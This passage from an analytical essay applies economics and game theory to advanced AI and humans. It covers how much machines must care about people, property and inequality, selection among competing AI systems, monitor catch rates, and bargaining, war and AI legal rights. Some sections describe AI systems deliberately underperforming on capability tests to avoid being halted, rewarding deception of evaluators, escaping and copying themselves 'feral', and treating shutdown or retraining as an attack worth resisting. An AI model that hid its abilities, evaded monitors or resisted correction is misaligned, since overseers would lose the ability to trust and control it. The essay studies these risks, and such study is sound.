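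Growth could reduce the share of resources that people need without reducing how much the machines must care about them. In the bottom rows of the table, that share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, yet the machines must care just as much, because they could do ten times as much with each unit of resources. Growth keeps the required level of care from rising only if resources become more productive in human hands as fast as in the machines'. Mohseni doubts that this could continue forever, since technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need only up to a point.

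The machine that surrounded the Sun needed a weight α of only one in a billion to spare the Earth, because its total output could never exceed 1 and the last bit of sunlight was worth almost nothing to it. Here, by contrast, the value of each unit rises with capability, as it would for a machine with an insatiable goal. With a satiable goal, the required α would stay bounded. The exact figures also depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs.

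Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if machines can get everything they want elsewhere, and that people who care only about consumption are easy to satisfy. But people may also want to be able to correct the machines, and a machine stands to lose from that even if limited resources are enough to satisfy its goal. Suppose the machine's goal is worth 0.8 to it, and control counts for a fifth of people's welfare. If full control meant a 50 percent chance that people would correct the machine, the machine would accept it only if α, the weight it gives to human welfare, were at least 0.67. If correction were certain, α would have to be at least 0.8. The more effective human oversight is, the more a machine has to care about people to accept it.

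Mohseni separately examines whether such care would survive competition among machines, and whether they could commit to it in advance.

### Living on what people own

Retired people already live without earning wages. According to Mohseni's summary, the economist Robin Hanson thinks a law all parties accept matters more than whether machines share our values. Under such a law, people could live on income from their property.

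Owning the plot would solve the cook's problem. She could turn down the 100 designs and keep growing her food, or lease the land if that would buy her more food than she could grow. If machines bid up the price of land, she would get richer. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes the best case for humans as one in which they receive their wages and all the income from land, while machines get only what they need to keep running. One way to reach it is for humans to own everything, including the machines. Korinek also argues that the economy may not always need human customers, since machines could produce solely for other machines.

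Many people own very little, though. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, report inequality in the United States on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. Income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of publicly traded shares more than 0.9. Assuming that AI is aligned with humans, they conclude that the policies most likely to permanently reduce inequality are giving everyone a stake in capital and paying everyone an income funded by taxes on capital.

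Owners could also fall behind if machines were allowed to own property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to hold property and make contracts, so that humans and AIs both have a reason to keep trading. In a discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether capable AIs would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage over AIs in producing some goods.

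Saving could have the same effect even if nobody broke the law. Suppose machines own 1 percent of all capital and reinvest everything, so their holdings grow by 18 percent a year, the growth rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations after full automation. If people spend part of their income, so their holdings grow by only 13 percent a year, the machines will own half of all capital after about 106 years. People would be far richer than today in most respects, but those who had sold their land might never be able to afford to buy it back.

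All of this assumes that the machines respect property. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) imagines an economy without law, which economists call a jungle, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In this economy, an AI stronger than every human takes all the resources if its goal is insatiable, but leaves what it doesn't need if its goal can be satisfied with less.

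Gans, an economist, then argues that an AI might choose not to become strong. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips and it starts out with no power to take anything. To gain that power, it has to build a second AI that specializes in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take its maker's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same danger people face in building a powerful AI, so it doesn't build the specialist. It can then get resources only through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that its existence can't make humans worse off.

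The argument works only if the paperclip AI is almost certain that the specialist would betray it. Suppose the paperclip AI has 10 of a town's 1,000 units of energy, and a loyal specialist would bring it all 1,000. If each unit is equally useful to its goal, it will build the specialist as long as the chance of loyalty is above 1 percent. An AI that was better than people at designing other AIs might be able to reach that level. Gans also acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and still keep its original goal, and he leaves open whether it could. His argument also doesn't rule out people building the specialist themselves, perhaps as a weapon.

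His conclusion about voluntary trade is also too broad. Voluntary trade protects people who own what they need, but the cook rents the plot her food comes from. If a machine leases that plot from her landlord, she loses her food even though the machine took nothing by force.

Machines might respect human property to protect their own. If they seized land from people, a stronger machine could later use the same excuse to seize it from them. Each machine therefore has a reason to defend property as long as none knows which will be strongest. That reason is weaker if the machines can agree to protect only each other's property.

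Property law protects a landowner only if someone stronger than the would-be buyer is willing to enforce it. Mohseni points out that once people have no leverage left, the enforcer will be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

### How much machines need people in late 2026

For now, machines depend heavily on human work. Growiec and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that full automation had not occurred, and that AI's economic effects had been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this partly to the time companies need to reorganize. As Restrepo puts it, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse." AI would be part of that collapse, because even an agent that can finish a day's programming alone still needs people to build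 its data center, make its chips and run the power stations. In Mohseni's terms, θ is probably close to 0.

But the machines' dependence on people could end suddenly. Suppose the machines need ten kinds of work to keep running and stop if any one is missing. Machines that can do nine still depend on people completely, but once they can do the tenth, they don't depend on people at all. Measured capabilities could therefore improve steadily while θ stayed at 0 until the last step. Mohseni recommends monitoring how capable AI systems are and how much of the labor, chips and power they need still requires humans.

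*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to remain useful for checking the machines' work, since unchecked mistakes can create legal liability, and for deciding what the machines should aim for. Both tasks draw on a person's experience of the world. But the paper calls people's advantage in setting aims "strictly provisional" and warns that machines may learn to simulate physical reality well enough to challenge human judgment. Growiec and colleagues suggest that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work, so manual workers could do better than office workers for a while.

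People could also reserve some jobs for themselves. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human if a machine were much better. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". But people may want priests and judges to be human for reasons other than skill, so the doctor is a harder test of whether people would reserve jobs for humans.

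## Selection among competing machines

A machine that leaves people enough to live on keeps less for itself than one that leaves them nothing. If machines that keep more also multiply faster, those that leave people enough could become rare, even if nobody built a machine to take anything from people.

Hinton's story of the two chatbots, which Noema sums up as a "survival-of-the-fittest evolutionary culling", is the shortest version of this argument. The winner's extra intelligence helps it get even more data centers. A modest difference in growth rates, if it lasts, is enough to give one chatbot most of the computing power. Suppose two chatbots start with equal computing power, and one adds 10 percent a year while the other adds 15. After 50 years the second has about 90 percent of the total.

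Hinton has also blamed the race between companies. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", while someone who cared about the future of humanity might try many approaches in the hope of developing better beings. He expects the result to be beings that "aren't nice" to us.

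Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made the fuller argument in 2023. He argued that companies and armies will hand more decisions to AI agents because their rivals do, and will copy whichever agents get the best results. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only not to get caught, so the second will sometimes do better. Hendrycks expects the winners to "tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". Even if some developers built machines that care about people, he argues, less caring machines would outcompete them.

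### What selection requires

Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the main philosophical reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets all three, though in unusual ways.

| Condition | Animals | AI systems today |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, random mutations | Developers train different models and change their data, instructions and tools |
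| Copying with inheritance | Offspring get their genes from their parents | Copies of a model are identical, and a new model draws on the code, data and methods of many earlier ones |
| Differences in spread | Some animals leave more offspring | Companies release, expand or retire models according to tests, costs and sales |

A new model can differ from the last in many ways at once, because engineers redesign it instead of waiting for copying errors. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, so a useful trait can spread between families of models. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) adds that a model can inherit what earlier models learned, as if a blacksmith's children were born with the muscles he built through work. A company can retire a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

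Engineers can also alter a trait as they copy it, which may matter more than selection does. The neuroscientist Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses an equation named after George Price to separate the two effects:

change in a trait's average = effect of selection + effect of changes between parent and offspring

Suppose half of a company's agents cut corners, and managers make 12 copies of each corner-cutter for every 10 of each careful agent. Selection alone raises the share of corner-cutters from 50 to 54.5 percent in one round. If engineers retrain a tenth of the corner-cutters' copies to be careful, the share falls to 49 percent. Animal breeders have no equally quick way to correct a trait. But the engineers have to know which copies to retrain, and the retraining has to work.

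### Dogs, airliners and chatbots

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as the evolution of wolves, but breeders have made many dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. Selection usually produces selfishness only when it is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight decides which variants reproduce. Developers still make that decision for AI, and they mostly want obedient products. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which could go beyond its users' instructions, and this fits the account well.

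Fierce competition between companies doesn't make selection blind. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich recall that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and that the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

The buyer of an AI agent, however, may gain from the harm it does, unlike airline passengers, who are on board when the plane crashes. An agent that wins contracts by misleading other companies serves its owner well, so he has good reason to order more copies. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine* that even hostile states wouldn't want weapons that turn on their makers. He is probably right, but those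 states might welcome weapons that take land and energy from everybody else. Domestication protects people from machines only to the extent that those who choose the machines suffer the harm or are held responsible for it.

A second group of critics, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, doubts that the breeders would stay in charge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control AI reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where humans don't. Their main objection to the comparison with farm animals, given in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their ability to control the animals' breeding, while developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode the developers' control.

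In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that chess computers have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. Developers select today's agents for skill at writing code and operating computers, and an agent would need those same skills to get around a restriction.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that testers can judge a complex system only by its behavior, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. A model that fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes the risk and points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. But a badly bred dog can hurt only a limited number of people, while a million copies of the flawed model, each doing one task a day, would cause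 about 100 disasters daily.

### Whether selection favors deception

Boudry also denies that selection favors deceptive models. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring if the trick works, but he says a released model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. When a model does deceive, its developers retrain it. Boudry cites the policy writer Will Rinehart's observation that successive models have scored better on alignment tests. That is some evidence of domestication, although progress has been uneven. GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 in the self-preservation test by Migliarini and colleagues.

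His argument leaves out what happens before release. Harris models AIs that design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each design gets. Suppose evaluators judge designs partly by impression. A design worth 7 points that seems 2 points better than it is will score 9 and get the computing power over a design worth 8 that is scored correctly. Harris proves that if deceiving evaluators adds to a design's score in this way, evolution selects for both real ability and deception.

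Boudry and Friederich objected that a machine would hide its motives only if it were already selfish, which makes the argument circular. Harris's result doesn't require a motive, because a design, like the moth, can benefit from a misleading appearance without intending to mislead. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 suggests that something similar can happen within a single training run, since later versions of the model sided more with whoever graded them. This evidence is indirect, because the training adjusted one model instead of selecting among competing machines.

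Harris suggests rewarding designs for objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that there is no evaluator to win over. This would remove one advantage of deception, but a machine can perform well on such a task and still treat people badly. Harris also finds that if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for humans, catastrophe remains possible even when the machines reach the highest possible score.

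### When machines choose their successors

Guided selection involves proposing new variants, choosing among them and paying for the computers that run them. People could hand these jobs to machines one at a time.

Machines already propose some of the changes that selection acts on. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, takes a programming agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on coding problems. In this way, its agents improve their own ability to program. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the process is still breeding, because people chose the coding problems and success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring, and he seems right about the experiment itself.

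But breeders who can only choose and fund designs have less influence than they might think. In Harris's model, the design that does best at first may not win, because a design's long-run success depends on how well its descendants design their own descendants. Suppose one design earns enough computing power for three copies, whose successors then merely replace themselves. Another earns enough for only one copy, but its successors double every generation. By the tenth generation, the first line has 3 members and the second has 512, even though a test of the two original designs would have favored the first.

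Boudry and Friederich expect that if machines also did the selecting, they would plan their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. That is plausible for one machine with no rivals, but people would then depend entirely on its goals, since it could use its foresight to breed successors that ignore people. With many rivals, each machine might plan carefully without any of them choosing the overall result. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition between human companies can produce outcomes nobody intended, and competition between more intelligent machines might do the same.

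Humans would lose control of selection once machines could also support themselves financially. Suppose agents rent servers with the money they earn, and setting up a copy costs $1,000. An honest agent earns $10 a day after expenses, so it can fund a copy every 100 days. An agent that defrauds its customers earns $20 a day and needs only 50 days. If every copy does the same, each honest agent becomes 8 after 300 days and each fraudulent one becomes 64. Customers could still refuse to pay an agent they had caught cheating, but no developer could retire it.

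Boudry calls this going feral. He agrees that it would be dangerous and thinks some AI systems will probably end up reproducing in the wild, through accident or deliberate release. Müller and colleagues warn that attempts to wipe them out could backfire, just as antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But parasites need their hosts, and a machine that could run its own power supply wouldn't need people.

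Software can evolve in this way. In Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites appeared, along with other parasites that preyed on them. But Tierra was a sealed environment, and its programs were very simple. Müller and colleagues cite newer experiments in which language models copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. For selection to occur after an escape, the escaped variants would have to copy themselves with differences, and some would have to spread at the expense of others over many generations. A reader of Boudry's essay offered the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that the line between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed, but an escape alone does not meet these conditions.

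Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how close a system is to that point. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would examine a model's abilities and the whole system around it.

### How many offenders people must catch

Mohseni's model, which earlier treated the machines as one party, can put a number on how strict the breeders must be. Suppose variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share x and keeps 1 − x. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. Misaligned variants therefore spread when

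σ × q < x

Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including when developers retire a machine or customers leave. The domestication reply amounts to a claim that σq is large.

If x is 0.2 and monitors catch 30 percent of offenders and take half of what they have, the expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is less than x. A misaligned variant then keeps 0.85 on average, while an aligned one keeps 0.80. That small advantage would take misaligned variants from 1 percent of the population to half of it in about 76 rounds of copying, or less than three months at one round a day. Catching more than 40 percent of offenders would prevent this, as would shutting down every offender caught, even if monitors still caught only 30 percent.

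People may be unable to watch millions of fast machines without using other machines as monitors. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors catch nobody, so detection falls as misalignment spreads. If monitors catch 80 percent of offenders when all of them are aligned, and still take half of what each offender has, the numbers are:

| Misaligned share of machines | Offenders caught | Expected sanction | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps |
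|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 56% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 24% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Misaligned variants die out below a tipping point of 50 percent and take over above it. Aligned machines are easier to displace the more resources they give up for people. If they left people 0.3 of the resources instead of 0.2, the tipping point would fall to 25 percent, and if people needed only 0.05, it would rise to 87.5 percent.

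With a tipping point of 50 percent, a rare mutant in nature would have to spread through half the population before it became dangerous, but software can change many machines at once. If one company's model ran 60 percent of the machines, including the monitors, a single faulty update could push the population past the tipping point overnight. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. Using another company's model would help only if it didn't share the same flaw, which is hard to guarantee when companies borrow each other's methods and train on each other's output.

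The assumption that machines multiply in proportion to what they keep fits the self-funding agents much better than today's models, whose numbers depend instead on what companies will pay to run. Under that assumption, Mohseni also finds that one well-aligned machine can't protect people by itself. When it provides for them, every other machine that cares about people a little has less reason to contribute. Those machines keep more and grow faster, so the well-aligned machine's share of the total shrinks until people have no more than they had before AI, and possibly less.

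## When bargaining fails and conflict begins

People who expected their share of land and energy to keep shrinking might try to shut the machines down while they still could, and machines that foresaw this might strike first. Yet most conflicts of interest never turn into wars, because fighting destroys part of what both sides want. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon built a model to explain why wars still happen. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this model to machines whose abilities roughly match ours and whose goals conflict with ours.

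### Why rivals usually settle

Suppose humans and machines both want a stock of resources worth 1. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the stock. The winner would get the remaining 0.8, so each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both sides would therefore prefer any deal that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6, because each side would get more than 0.4.

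In general, if humans would win with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the resources, both sides prefer peace as long as the human share is

more than p × (1 − d) and less than 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d)

(Goldstein's preprint gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the share the machines expect from war. The upper limit is what remains for humans after the machines receive that share.) The gap between the two limits is always d, the fraction that war would destroy, so a deal is possible even when one side is much stronger.

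How good a deal humans can get depends on their odds of winning a conflict. If the machines would win 95 percent of the time, the human share in a deal could range from 0.04 to 0.24. Humans would be right to accept a share in that range, but they could end up much poorer than before the machines came, like the residents of the town who took a fifth of its resources to avoid a scramble.

### When both sides expect to win

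The calculation assumes the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose instead that the machines put their chance of winning at 70 percent and humans put theirs at 60 percent. The machines then want at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and humans want at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Together they want 1.04, which is more than there is to divide, so they fight.

Two sides can be slightly overconfident and still reach a deal. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a deal is possible unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 percent. If war would destroy half, even two sides that were both certain of winning could agree to split the resources equally. But if it would destroy only 5 percent, estimates adding up to 106 percent would prevent a deal. The less a war would destroy, the more easily overconfidence can start one.

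Goldstein thinks humans and machines would be unusually likely to misjudge each other. We can't work out a machine's odds of winning a war from its test scores. There are also no past wars of this kind to learn from, whereas human enemies have often fought over the same border before. The two sides would be vulnerable to different weapons, since germs that kill people don't harm computers. Developers also can't look up a machine's plans.

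All this makes the odds uncertain for both sides, but they needn't disagree about them. If neither knew anything, both might assume even odds and settle. Goldstein considers this objection and answers that people and machines may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may also assume that machines will always be docile. A town council certain of winning would demand 0.8 and leave the machines 0.2, so the machines would fight if they thought they had more than a 25 percent chance of winning. Confidence that the machines will never rebel could therefore help cause a rebellion if they have goals of their own.

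### Why a capable machine might hide it

A machine might have reason to look weaker than it is, whereas a country that wants better terms usually tries to look stronger. Mohseni considers a case where people test each machine and would halt any that they knew to be highly capable, but would let a less capable one continue. A machine can deliberately do badly on the test.

Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to a highly capable machine, hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 5, and evaluators catch 40 percent of the machines that hide it. The machine can expect a net payoff of 55 from hiding and nothing from being honest, so it hides. Evaluators would have to catch more than 95 percent to deter it. Mohseni proves that in such a case every highly capable machine hides, as long as such machines are rare enough that people don't halt all of them.

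An aligned machine might also hide its abilities when tested. If it expected to cure diseases, it would have a reason to avoid a halt, because a halt could keep those cures from patients. Deliberate underperformance therefore doesn't prove that a machine means people harm, though people who caught it would find that hard to believe. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on such tests. The experiments show that models can do this, but not that they would do it unprompted.

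Hiding also makes people and machines more likely to disagree about the odds. In the earlier example, the people might put their chance of winning at 60 percent because the machines had done badly on the tests, while the machines knew that they themselves had a 70 percent chance.

### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war can still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose humans would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today. There are two rounds, each with resources worth 1, and the winner of a war in the first round keeps the 80 percent of resources left in both rounds. If humans fight now, they can expect resources worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12.

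If peace holds in the first round, the machines become stronger before the second. Suppose they can then dictate terms and leave humans only what humans could expect to get by fighting at that point. The most humans can get from peace is everything in the first round plus that small share of the second.

| Machines' chance of winning in the second round | Humans' share of the second round | Most that peace can give humans | What humans expect from fighting now |
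|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 85% | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

If the machines' chance of winning a fight will rise from 30 to 80 percent, they can keep the peace by giving humans at least 96 percent of the resources today. If it will rise from 30 to 95 percent, humans will fight before it does, even if the machines offer them everything today.

War is also bad for the machines, which can expect only 0.48 from it. If they kept a promise to leave humans 0.15 of the second round, humans would get 1.15 in total and the machines 0.85, so both would do better than by fighting. But once the machines had a 95 percent chance of winning, they would have no reason to hand over more than 0.04. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later.

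The result depends on the machines' power to set the terms. If humans could still get the best possible deal in the second round, their share would be 0.24 even at 95 percent. Peace could then be worth up to 1.24, and humans would have no reason to fight.

Some historians apply this reasoning to 1914, arguing that Germany fought partly to stop Russia from growing stronger. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before Iraq could build a weapon. Goldstein adds that the rising side may see an attack coming and strike first. Machines could gain power much faster than any country has. Their performance has improved predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and machines are starting to help build better machines.

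People might start a war with machines without realizing it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein count shutting a machine down or retraining it as an attack, because either one stops it from achieving its goal. A company that replaced an old model with a better one would probably consider the change routine maintenance.

### Halting the machines instead of fighting them

Mohseni studies a milder version of the same problem, in which humans can halt the development of more capable machines and keep the deal they have. Suppose that deal is worth 0.7 to humans and 0.3 to the machines. The next generation would raise the total from 1 to 4, but humans expect to get only 0.5, less than they have now, so they halt. If the machines could commit to leaving humans 1, both sides would gain from continuing. Mohseni proves that when machines can make a binding promise about the later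 division, humans halt only if continuing could not make both sides better off.

A commitment between people and machines may fail if the machines later become clever enough to get around it. Its terms also depend on which side is stronger when they agree to it, so Mohseni recommends building such commitments while people can still halt the machines.

Machines that cared enough about people would not need to promise anything, but they would have to care a lot. In the earlier example, α had to be 0.84 to keep people as well off as before AI. If halting development would secure people a welfare of 0.8 instead of 0.63, they would let it continue only if α were at least 0.91.

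A moderate amount of care can even make halting more common, because it improves the deal people have today and so gives them more to lose. In an example Mohseni computed, people halted wastefully in most cases when the machines didn't care about them, in even more when the machines cared moderately, and in none once α was close to 1.

### Bargaining over the off switch

Some deals fail because the thing in dispute is a source of power. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever held the high ground would have the advantage in the next war, so neither side could safely give it up in exchange for a promise.

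An off switch raises a similar problem. Suppose the council and the waterworks machine each have a 50 percent chance of winning a conflict, and the council asks the machine to accept an off switch. Accepting would cut the machine's chance of winning to 10 percent, so the share it could hold out for would fall from 0.4 to 0.08. The council could promise to keep giving it 0.4, but the machine could not enforce that promise once the switch was in place.

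When a machine asks to improve itself, the council could allow a small improvement as a compromise, but that would make the machine a little stronger and its next request a little harder to refuse.

This difficulty arises only if the machine loses something by being switched off. Russell's uncertain robot loses nothing when an informed person switches it off, so it would accept this without compensation.

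### Keeping a war limited

If a war does start, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is better only if a side thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

Enemies often can't discuss limits on a conflict, so they look for one that both will recognize. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a limit a focal point. A river or a coastline can work as one, and so can a refusal to use any nuclear weapons. "Only a few nuclear weapons" would work much less well, because each side might have a different number in mind.

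These limits tend to hold when both sides have the same thing to lose. One country spares another's cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein points out that machines may have no cities, territory or civilians, so people would have nothing similar to threaten or spare in return. Data centers may also be in human cities, where people could hardly bomb them without killing nearby residents.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry by giving machines a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a similar list for nuclear war in 1955. The list for machines would probably protect cities less well than the threat of retaliation against other cities does now, because a machine with copies elsewhere could lose a data center and carry on, while people killed in a city can't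 be restored from a backup.

### Measuring machines and slowing them down

Better tests should reduce the risk that the two sides misjudge the odds. Goldstein recommends tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include machines.

But accurate tests can also cause a conflict by revealing how strong the machines are about to become. In the table, people who expect the machines' chance to rise to 80 percent can accept a deal. If a better test shows it will rise to 95 percent, they have a reason to attack. Measurement doesn't solve the commitment problem, so Goldstein also proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems.

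In the two-round example, a limit would keep the peace if it held the machines' later chance of winning below 85 percent. With more rounds ahead, the limit would have to be stricter. Suppose there are ten rounds worth 1 each. Humans with a 70 percent chance of winning expect 5.6 from fighting now. If their chance will fall to 60 percent in the next round and the machines will then dictate terms, they can get at most 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 9 = 5.32 from peace, so they fight. If their chance will fall only to 65 percent, they can get up to 5.68 from peace, which is more than they expect from fighting.

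Limiting the machines' growth to five percentage points per round would keep the peace through all ten rounds, because it removes the reason for a sudden attack. By the last round, however, humans would have only a 25 percent chance of winning a conflict, and the machines could leave them as little as 0.2.

People would also have to enforce the limit, and a rule that halts machines above a certain capability gives the machines a reason to appear less capable. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt them on capability alone. It could also depend on how much the machines still need people, which would be harder to disguise than a test score because people can see whether humans still run the power stations.

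### Contracts and property for machines

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law so that machines have more to gain from peace. They begin with a bleaker model than Fearon's, in which the two sides can't make a deal at all:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machines attack | 1,000 each | Machines 5,000, humans 0 |
| Machines leave humans alone | Machines 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

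Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates it, because machines are property and their owners may delete them or break any promise made to them. They say how the figures compare matters more than their exact values, and they acknowledge that other games could also describe the situation.

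A right not to be deleted might prevent conflict, but only if there is enough for machines and their owners to share. Suppose a one-sided attack were worth 5,000, and the law made humans treat obedient machines better, so that a machine which obeyed got 1,500 and its owners got 3,500. The machine would get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and the owners would get more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no such law could work, because the machine would still need more than 1,000 and its owners more than 3,000. Machines might also doubt that people would keep a promise that cost them money.

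Salib and Goldstein prefer to let machines make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They don't expect a contract not to go to war to work, because after a war there might be no court left to enforce it. They hope instead for many small contracts, such as one that trades computing power for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

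This calculation leaves out the preference for earlier gains and the risk that trade will end. A heavy enough discount on later gains keeps the total below 5,000 however long trade continues, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they write that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary. With one exchange a day, a machine needs more than four and a half years of trade to earn 5,000. If it expected to stop needing people before then, it would do better to attack at once. A known end date, even a distant one, would make each side want to strike just before the other did.

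Trade also doesn't remove the fear of attack. Suppose long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that keeps trading gets nothing if the other attacks, so it should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance that the other will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving machines legal rights would help by signaling that people intended to trade.

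Evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade can make peace more likely. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily. It also comes from groups whose members could remain useful to each other, whereas humans and machines might not.

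Rights could also make machines stronger, since a machine that can own property can buy computers or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights only on condition that machines don't use their wealth to become more able to harm people. They would also refuse machines any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their abilities private. But a machine with an insatiable goal would especially want these rights, so the dispute over self-improvement would remain.

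### What rights would change for a machine with other goals

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports legal rights for a related reason. Machines without rights have to hide any goals their owners dislike, because the owners could shut them down or alter them. For example, a machine about as capable as a person that wanted paperclips would risk being switched off if it stole them. If it could own property, it could earn money and buy them openly.

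A commenter replied that the law has to forbid some actions, and that a machine will look for ways around it whenever a forbidden action would serve its goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could make more by owning property, but it might make even more by also committing a crime in secret. The commenter also thought that laws work among people largely because most people want the approval of those they respect. If most police officers and judges cared only about their own interests, courts would soon stop protecting anyone's contracts.

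Barnett answered that people mostly avoid cheating because it rarely benefits them, and that societies change the rules when it starts to. He gave the example of schools, which might respond to students' use of ChatGPT by having them work under supervision. His answer is reasonable for machines that people can supervise, but a rule works only if someone can enforce it against the strongest machine.

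Secrecy raises a further problem for Fearon's model. In the commenter's example, a machine could double its wealth by releasing a disease and has a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If getting caught means losing everything, its expected wealth is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so the crime is profitable on average. People would gladly pay the machine not to release the disease, but it can't ask for payment without revealing its plan, so negotiations never begin even though both sides would prefer a deal.

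### Whether machines would bother to fight

Unequal rivals often leave each other alone. People could probably kill a great many of the jellyfish that sting swimmers, but swimmers usually just move to another beach. Rival gangs sometimes divide a city because fighting for all of it would do them too much damage. A more capable machine would be better at destroying people, but also at finding ways to avoid them.

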